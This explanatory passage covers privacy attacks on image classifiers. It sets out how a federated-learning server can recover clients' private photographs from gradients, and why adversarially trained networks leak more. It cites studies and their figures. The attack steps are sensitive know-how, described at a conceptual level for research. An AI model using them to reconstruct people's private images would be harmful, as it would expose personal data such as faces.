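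Under the adapted attack, Trap-MID leaked more than the undefended network did under the standard attack. NegLS suppresses the gradients that the attack uses, but this hid most of the weakness without removing it, as gradient masking does with a network's weakness to adversarial examples.

In model inversion, an attacker can get private data from the finished model without seeing the client's message. The input gradient still only guides a search, but the search can produce an image of a person's face.

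### The privacy cost of robust training

Adversarial training makes a model's input gradients less useful for fooling it, but it can also make private data easier to recover. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that all six robust training methods it tested made it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data. *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training made model inversion feasible on CIFAR-10 networks.

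Zhang, Chen and Li (2022), in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, showed a similar effect on gradient inversion. The server in their setup has the model and a client's averaged parameter gradient, and doesn't tamper with the weights. The attack recovers each image's features (the activations that enter the last layer), then searches for an image with those features.

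The last layer has one list of weights for each class. Suppose only one image in the batch belongs to class k, and the model gives it probability p for that class. The image adds −(1 − p) times its features to the gradient for that class's weights. Every other image adds its features times the probability the model wrongly gives it for class k. If p is 99.9%, the first image's features are multiplied by only −0.001, and one other image with a 0.2% probability for class k would outweigh it. Adversarial examples are designed to lower p. At p = 0.3, the multiplier is −0.7 and the image's features dominate.

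Labels are also easy to read from the parameter gradients. ReLU features are never negative, so only classes that occur in the batch can have negative entries in their rows of the final layer's weight gradient.

The second step works only if the features identify the image. In an ordinary network, a noisy pattern can have almost the same features as a photograph, so the search returns noise. A robust network's features hardly change unless the image changes visibly, so an image with matching features tends to look like the original. The search recovers the adversarial version that the client trained on, which differs only slightly from the private photograph.

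Zhang and colleagues used fully trained networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class. They put each photograph in five random batches and counted its best result. With ResNet-18 and batches of 256, the server recovered the features of about 3,500 photographs almost perfectly when the network was adversarially trained, and of fewer than 1,000 when it wasn't. Among the adversarially trained networks, the number ranged from about 1,000 for a wide ResNet to 4,000 for VGG-16.

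Many of the final images clearly showed the object, often in fine detail, whereas ordinary networks gave uninterpretable patterns. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, with lower scores meaning a closer match. Reconstructions from a robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.4424 at a batch size of 256, while the best earlier attack scored 0.4840 with batches of only eight.

These conditions favour the attacker. The client takes a single training step, and the method assumes that no two images in a batch share a label. Zhang and colleagues say this generally holds for random batches, but in a batch of 256 drawn from 1,000 equally common classes, about 23% of the images would share a label with another. A person's own photographs probably cover far fewer classes, which would make shared labels more common. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, conclude more generally that gradient inversion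 has "inherent limitations" when clients train in practical ways.

Later work tests the link between robustness and privacy using model inversion instead of federated learning, and the results depend on how researchers measure the leak. In Smith and colleagues' table, the standard classifier recognised fewer faces reconstructed from adversarially trained networks than from the undefended one, which would mean that robust training helps privacy. The robust classifier gave the opposite result for the same images, and Smith and colleagues don't treat either classifier as ground truth. A third measure, the distance between each reconstruction and the real photographs according to a face-recognition network, also gave mixed results. The network trained with the smaller ε gave closer faces than the undefended network under the standard attack (0.758 against 0.806), but the undefended network gave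 closer faces under the adapted attack (0.712 against 0.758).

The broader pattern is more consistent. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts leakage from accuracy and robustness, using undefended networks and three defences, then tested it on five other defences and on common training methods. It explained about 60% of the variation in leakage with the standard attack and classifier, and 74% with the adapted attack and robust classifier. The network in the last row of the table shows the same relationship. It learned to rely on features too faint for people to see, which made its faces very hard to reconstruct but also made it easier to fool.

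The two defences are not always independent. When a developer uses adversarial training to make a model resist adversarial examples, it also changes how much each parameter gradient reveals about the training data. Training with noise for privacy can also mask input gradients. Hiding individual parameter gradients still helps protect the data. If secure aggregation combined the gradients of four clients with 256 ImageNet photographs each, the server would receive only the sum for 1,024 images from 1,000 classes. Some labels would have to repeat, and the first step of Zhang and colleagues' attack would return mixtures for those classes.
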